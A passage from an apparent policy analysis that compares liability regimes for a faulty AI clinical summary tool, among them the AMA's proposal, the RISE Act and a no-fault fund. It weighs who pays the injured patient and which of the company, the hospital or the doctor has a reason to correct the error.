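| No-fault fund with flat fees | Fee only | Fee only | Fee only | $600,000 | Nobody in particular |

The second and third rows are both versions of the AMA's proposal. Its policy seems to intend the second when a hospital requires the tool, but a badly drafted law could produce the third, which protects the doctor at the patient's expense. That risk is greater when the doctor chose the tool herself, because no institution required it and a legislature might forget to specify who takes on her share of the liability.

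The last column matters because the three defendants can do different things about the error. Suppose the company could correct its software for $400,000 and expects one injury like this if it doesn't. In each of the first four rows, the correction would save the company money. Under the RISE Act, it would have no direct legal reason to make the correction once it had disclosed the fault, though hospitals that read the model card might buy from another company.

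The hospital could run its test with invented records for perhaps $10,000, which is worth doing if it expects to pay even a small part of a claim. The doctor's check takes about a minute, but she cannot know which patient needs it, so she would have to check them all. With 20 patients a day, she would spend 20 minutes repeating work that the hospital bought the software to save.

On these figures, the version of the AMA's proposal in which the hospital takes on the doctor's share is the best of the seven for both the patient and prevention. It pays the patient in full and puts the cost on the two organizations that can correct the software or stop requiring its use. The law should still make an exception for a doctor who sees the pulse of 28 and does nothing, because the summary is then no longer why the patient goes untreated.
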